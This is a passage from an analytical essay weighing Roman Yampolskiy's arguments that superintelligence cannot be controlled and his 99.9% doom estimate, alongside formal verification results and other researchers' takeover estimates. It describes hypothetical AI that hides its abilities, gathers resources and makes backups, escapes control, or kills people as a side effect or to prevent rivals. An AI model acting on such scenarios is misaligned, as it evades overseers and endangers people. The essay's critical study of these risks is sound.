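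The first point was tested in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains why.

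The community checked four things. The hypothesis was stated correctly, since the statement was already in Lean's standard library of mathematics and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Two separate tools showed that the code proved that exact statement and not a similar one. Finally, several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

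Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The chain of checkers therefore still ends in an assumption, as Yampolskiy says it must, but most mathematicians routinely make that assumption. Several independently written checkers are also unlikely to share a bug.

Nobody had understood the proof at that point, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German report on the certification. This weakens the link between Yampolskiy's claims about explanation and those about verification. He lists proofs that are too long to survey among the reasons people would not understand a superintelligence. But people can know that a proof is correct without understanding it or trusting whoever wrote it. Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one, so a fairly simple program can check the work of a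 much more capable author.

Verifying software is closer to the problem of AI safety, and it has also progressed recently. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. The project turned existing tests, which check whether a program crashes on many different inputs, into proofs that cover every input up to a certain size. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

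The guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will exit normally without memory errors, but a real computer could still behave differently from the model. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about these methods but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

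Neither project involved a system that rewrites itself. Developers could handle such a system by requiring a new proof before every change, or by not letting it change its own code. A bigger difficulty is that a language model's behaviour comes mostly from the billions of numbers it learned in training. A proof that the software running the model will never crash would not show whether the model's advice is honest.

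### Stating what "safe" means

The strongest reply on Yampolskiy's side is that both of these successes began with an exact statement of what to prove. Lean's library already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge released his proof. "Exits without a memory error" is also precise enough for a computer to check. Nobody has written a comparable definition of "safe for humanity", and without one, nobody can prove that a system meets that standard, however good the provers and checkers become.

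Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work on formal verification, describe a milder version of this problem for ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Even a flawless proof misses anything important that the specification leaves out. They write for a company that sells this expertise, but the limits of the library proofs support their point.

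People disagree about what a safety specification should include. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that researchers understand alignment mostly by intuition and have yet to formalise it properly. They point out that people's values change and that their short-term and long-term wishes often conflict. They add that any guarantee about the real world also depends on physics, and that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world.

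I find this more convincing than the argument from Rice's theorem, and it is a different kind of argument. Rice's theorem applies to properties that someone has already defined exactly, and nobody has yet defined "safe for humanity" that way, though that could change. Engineers can already state some narrower requirements exactly, such as that a program will always halt when it receives a stop command. Proving that would give people a little more control without settling what is good for humanity, but the proof would cover the program and not everything the AI might already have started.

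Brcic and Yampolskiy take a similar position. They conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI 100% safe, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They ask how strong a guarantee would be enough, and compare the question to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite gain or loss outweighs everything else.

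## How likely he thinks catastrophe is, and what he would do about it

Yampolskiy accepts in his academic work that probabilistic guarantees of safety are possible, but most headlines about him give a 99.9% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In the interviews, the host usually supplied that number. Yampolskiy went along with it, but he means something narrower by it than the headlines suggest.

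### Where the 99.9% comes from

*Business Insider* reported the figure after his June 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman. In the podcast transcript, Fridman is the one who gives a number, describing Yampolskiy's estimate as "99.99 and many more nines". When Fridman asked him directly for the odds over a hundred years, Yampolskiy answered with his perpetual motion comparison and gave no number. He did say "99.9" more than an hour later, but he was talking about formal verification. He said that with enough resources, engineers could reach that level of confidence in a system and keep improving it, but never get to 100%.

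He has not disowned the figure, though. When Joe Rogan brought up 99.9% in July 2025, Yampolskiy replied, "It's another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely," according to Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*. Geoff Nielson, host of the podcast *Digital Disruption*, asked him whether 99.99% within a hundred years was right. "Keep adding nines," he said. He explained that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each new reason should logically add another nine.

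Raising the probability of catastrophe from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts the chance of survival from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so each new reason has to remove nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The reasons also have to be independent, but most of them probably share the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, and none of them applies if nobody does.

The figure had not changed by 2026. VladTV put 99.9% in a headline in June, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) repeated it in October, again as the chance of extinction within a century. But when Nate Hagens asked on The Great Simplification in September whether he had changed his odds, Yampolskiy said the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" and that the individual nines don't measure anything. He argued that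 if people build general superintelligence, they won't be able to control it, and then it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

On this reading, the 99.9% applies only if people build superintelligence, and it isn't tied to a date. Separately, Yampolskiy told Hagens that the leading labs would probably "get there" in 2027, but then explained that he meant the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He didn't know how long that process would take.

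### Extinction, suffering and loss of meaning

Yampolskiy also distinguishes several bad outcomes, which the headlines reduce to extinction. He listed three for Fridman: everyone is dead, everyone wishes they were dead, or people lose their purpose, which he calls ikigai risk. He added that an AI might keep people safe but make every decision for them, as keepers do for zoo animals.

His main example of mass suffering is a malicious person who uses AI to torture everyone for as long as possible. Death normally limits how long torture can last, but an AI that had solved ageing could remove that limit. He suggested to Hagens that an AI might also cause suffering out of scientific curiosity about pain. He gives no separate probability for any of these outcomes.

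Loss of meaning, unlike the other two, could happen even if people stayed in control, because an obedient AI that did every job would still end people's careers. Fridman pointed out that people still enjoy chess although computers play it far better. Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a virtual universe to live in as they like. He isn't consistent about how serious the problem is. In April 2026, according to The Singju Post, he dismissed the idea that people without jobs could go fishing, saying eight billion others would be at the same lake. In September he told Hagens that retired people manage without work, and that they could socialise or go fishing.

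What the 99.9% means depends on which of these outcomes it includes. Konstantin Kisin suggested on *Triggernometry* that an AI might look after people as well-fed pets. Yampolskiy agreed that this was possible and called it "one of the better outcomes", though he pointed out that owners sometimes neuter their pets or put them down. If life as a pet counts as doom, doom means little more than losing control. Extinction alone has to be less likely than losing control, because people could lose control and survive as pets.

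### What it takes to reach 99.9%

For AI to cause a catastrophe in the way Yampolskiy describes, three things have to happen. Someone has to build superintelligence, it has to escape control, and the result has to be catastrophic. The overall probability is the product of three factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(escapes control, if built) × P(catastrophe, if it escapes)

The values below are only illustrations.

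| Assumption | Built | Escapes control | Catastrophe follows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three likely | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Control impossible | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 72% |
| Control impossible and superintelligence certain | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| All three almost certain | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 99.9% |

No factor can be greater than 1, so the product can't be higher than the smallest factor. For the product to reach 99.9%, every factor has to be at least 99.9%, and three equal factors would each have to be about 99.97%. Yampolskiy's impossibility argument applies only to the second factor. Even a perfect proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would raise the first estimate in the table only from 68% to 72%.

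Yampolskiy gave Nielson two reasons for stopping short of 100%. One of his proofs might contain a mistake, and there is a "tiny chance" that people will be sensible enough to build only narrow tools. Both chances have to be very small for the probability of catastrophe to be 99.9%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the impossibility argument is wrong, which seems modest given that he and Brcic call the proof of uncontrollability less than rigorous in their own survey. Then, even if the other two factors were certain, the probability could reach 99.9% only if people would lose control at least 99% of the time when the argument is wrong.

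The long period makes high figures easier to reach, because small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. To reach 99.9% in a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 6.7%, which would mean even odds of catastrophe within ten years.

This supports Yampolskiy's emphasis on controlling AI indefinitely. He asked Fridman to imagine a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That is about three billion billion decisions, so an error rate of one in a billion billion would still produce around three errors. But few errors would be fatal, and the yearly risk might not stay constant. If it started at 1% and halved every decade as people learned from experience, the total risk would never exceed about 18%. Yampolskiy expects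 the yearly risk to rise instead, because he thinks the gap in ability between people and AI will keep growing.

### Why an uncontrolled AI might kill people

He gives the least argument for the third factor in his interviews. His favourite illustration compares people to squirrels. He told Rogan that more funding will not help people control a superintelligence, just as no group of squirrels could work out how to control humans, even with more acorns. He told Fridman and Kisin that squirrels could never foresee the ways humans might kill them. For the same reason, he sees little value in asking how AI would kill everyone. He can name possible methods, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses, but he expects a superintelligence to think of something new.

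Both points are about what a superintelligence could do, not why it would want to. People could kill every squirrel in a city park, but they mostly leave them alone. However, people have driven other species to extinction without disliking them, by clearing land for farms.

Yampolskiy's argument about motive is closer to the farming case. An AI might cool the planet to make its computers run more efficiently, or turn the planet into fuel, and people would die as a side effect. He told Kisin that these examples were "not grounded in anything". In his view, the problem is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, because developers train AI systems and then study the result, much as biologists study a new species. He also gave a strategic reason: an AI could be safer without people, because they might create a rival superintelligence.

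These are good reasons to think that losing control would be extremely dangerous, but they don't justify putting the third factor at 99.9%, at least if catastrophe means extinction. That figure would require almost every uncontrolled AI to have both a reason to destroy or displace people and too little concern for them to hold back. If developers can't tell what a system has learned to care about, they can't guarantee that it cares about people, but they also can't be 99.9% sure that it doesn't.

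### Learning from smaller failures

Fridman's main objection was that AI improves gradually. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, but each AI model is somewhat more capable than the last, so people can study how models go wrong while the stakes are low. He expected the first serious accident to make everyone take the danger seriously, and engineers and regulators to respond well before AI could threaten civilisation.

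Yampolskiy doubted that people would respond. When three models in a row cause no disaster, he said, developers take that as a reason to release the fourth. He compared accidents to vaccines, because a small dose of harm makes society better at tolerating a larger one. If an AI accident killed 12 people, he said, others would point out that smoking kills far more, and carry on. He asked whether anyone would approve cars today if their inventor said they would kill 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman put the real number at 30,000 to 40,000 and thought most people would accept it for the benefits. Yampolskiy replied that such a trade needs data, which nobody has for superintelligence.

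He also argued that the warning might come too late. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it. In his example, a model starts a nine-month training run at about human level and becomes superintelligent after two months, so it is already dangerous when testing begins. A capable system might also behave well for years while it gathered resources and made backups. Fridman found it hard to believe that a model could hide abilities far greater than those it showed. Yampolskiy compared such a model to a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head, an ability nobody would discover unless they thought to ask about it.

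The events of 2026 give each of them some support. Yampolskiy told Hagens that he had expected the escape of AI agents that summer to scare people out of building anything more capable, and that it was "a bit annoying" that it hadn't. But he also listed some "positive signs": the US government had acted against some models, at least two labs had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks, and about 1,200 people at leading labs had asked the government to make a slowdown possible. This is more than one would expect from the vaccine comparison, though far less than he thinks is necessary.

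### Other people's estimates

Other researchers' figures range from almost zero to above 90%, but they often refer to different events.

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years |
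| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% in one year, near 50% in three | AI takeover; the three-year figure assumes that labs fail to act |

LeCun thinks AI is less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid is. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said his own impression was above 50%, but he lowered his figure to account for others' views. He has sounded more urgent since. LiFO's *Τζέφρι Χίντον* (2026), a Greek news report from November, reports his warning that AI could cause a serious large-scale incident this year or next. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

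Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute. His estimate is the easiest to compare with Yampolskiy's because both assume that someone builds superintelligence, but Irving's is only 50%.

Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Field (2026) covered his November lectures in Toronto for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and that nobody could stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he did not equate takeover with extinction.

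A few days later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gave Christiano's one-year estimate, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* gave his three-year estimate. The three-year estimate is more alarming in the short run than Yampolskiy's 99.9% within a century. A 50% risk over three years averages about 21% a year, roughly three times the constant annual rate that would produce Yampolskiy's figure.

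Christiano also separates the steps that Yampolskiy combines. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If his 10% rests on the same assumptions, he gives such a system roughly a 30% chance of taking over within that year. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, but he hopes AI will help find one that works. Yampolskiy puts the chance of lasting control at practically zero.

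Critics of p(doom) object that people who quote it often leave out what counts as doom, by when, and whether they assume someone builds AGI. Isaac King made this case in a January 2024 LessWrong post titled "Stop talking about p(doom)". Some critics see the number mainly as a way for people to signal that they take AI risk seriously. Yampolskiy's figure is open to all of these objections. It also looks far more precise than it could be, since nobody has a record of thousands of similar cases that would distinguish 99% from 99.9%. He largely conceded this in his remark to Hagens about the nines.

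He can also be careless with other people's numbers. He told Rogan that AI company leaders were all on record as putting the chance that humanity dies at 20 to 30%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have publicly said only that the risk is above zero. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance, but of things going "really, really badly".

His practical case doesn't depend on the probability of doom being so close to 100%, however. When Fridman doubted that AGI was close, Yampolskiy replied that even a 10% chance of being wrong was too much when "we're betting all of humanity". A year later, Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%. Someone who accepts that figure has ample reason to ask whether superintelligence is worth building.

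### Narrow AI instead

Yampolskiy thinks people should never build superintelligence and should build narrow systems instead. Developers would choose a specific problem, train a model only on relevant data, and leave a person to decide when to use it. He often cites protein folding as an example, and he suggested breast cancer detection to Kisin. He thinks narrow AI could even solve ageing. He also told Fridman that separate systems would spread power out, as governments do by dividing it between legislature, executive and courts.

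He admitted to Nielson that the line between narrow and general AI becomes fuzzy for large neural networks, and that an advanced narrow system could become more general or be adapted for other uses. He still thinks restricting training data would help, because a model trained only on chess is very unlikely to learn synthetic biology. Restricting the data won't help when the narrow field is itself dangerous. A model trained on biology to cure diseases might also help someone create a disease, a danger he accepts for AI tools in general.

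Critics also ask what people would give up. Yampolskiy says narrow tools can provide most of the benefits, and he told Nielson that there was no reason to gamble everything for "another 1% of wealth". This is optimistic, because he also estimates that free labour from general AI would be worth about $10 trillion a year, which is why investors want it. Researchers also used Claude, a general-purpose model, to produce some of the most impressive recent results, including Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the software proofs for 123 libraries. Yampolskiy's rule against training on all available data would exclude models like Claude, although they are not superintelligent by his definition.

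The same problem arises in law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine argued in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. On Yampolskiy's account, a ban that applied only once a system was clearly superintelligent would come too late, so a useful ban has to cover some systems that are not yet dangerous.

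Enforcement may be the hardest part, and Yampolskiy himself has made many of the arguments that it would be difficult. He told Fridman that governments can't meaningfully monitor training runs, and that limits on their size are "security theater" because computing keeps getting cheaper. He suggested that within five years someone might be able to train a dangerous model on a desktop computer. He supports regulation anyway, because red tape slows companies down and moves money from computing to lawyers. That might provide more time, but he says he wants a permanent ban, which would have to work even when the necessary hardware was cheap.

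He appeals instead to self-interest. AI executives are young and rich, he says, and a superintelligence would take power away from both the American president and the Chinese Communist Party. A company can't stop alone, because investors would replace its leaders and its rivals would carry on, so he wants the two governments to make all the labs stop together.

Kisin objected that if America doesn't build superintelligence, China will. Yampolskiy called this "the dumbest argument ever". Kisin's better version was that AI will be a powerful weapon before it becomes uncontrollable, and whichever country has it first could dominate the other. Yampolskiy accepted this for the period when AI is still a tool, but said that period would be short. After that, he argued, it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, because nobody will control it.

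If both governments believed this, neither would gain by cheating on an agreement to stop, and a deal would be much easier than nuclear disarmament. But they would have to believe it before seeing it happen, and agree on where the tool stage ends. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling superintelligence, or that it can safely go one step further than its rival, still has a reason to race.
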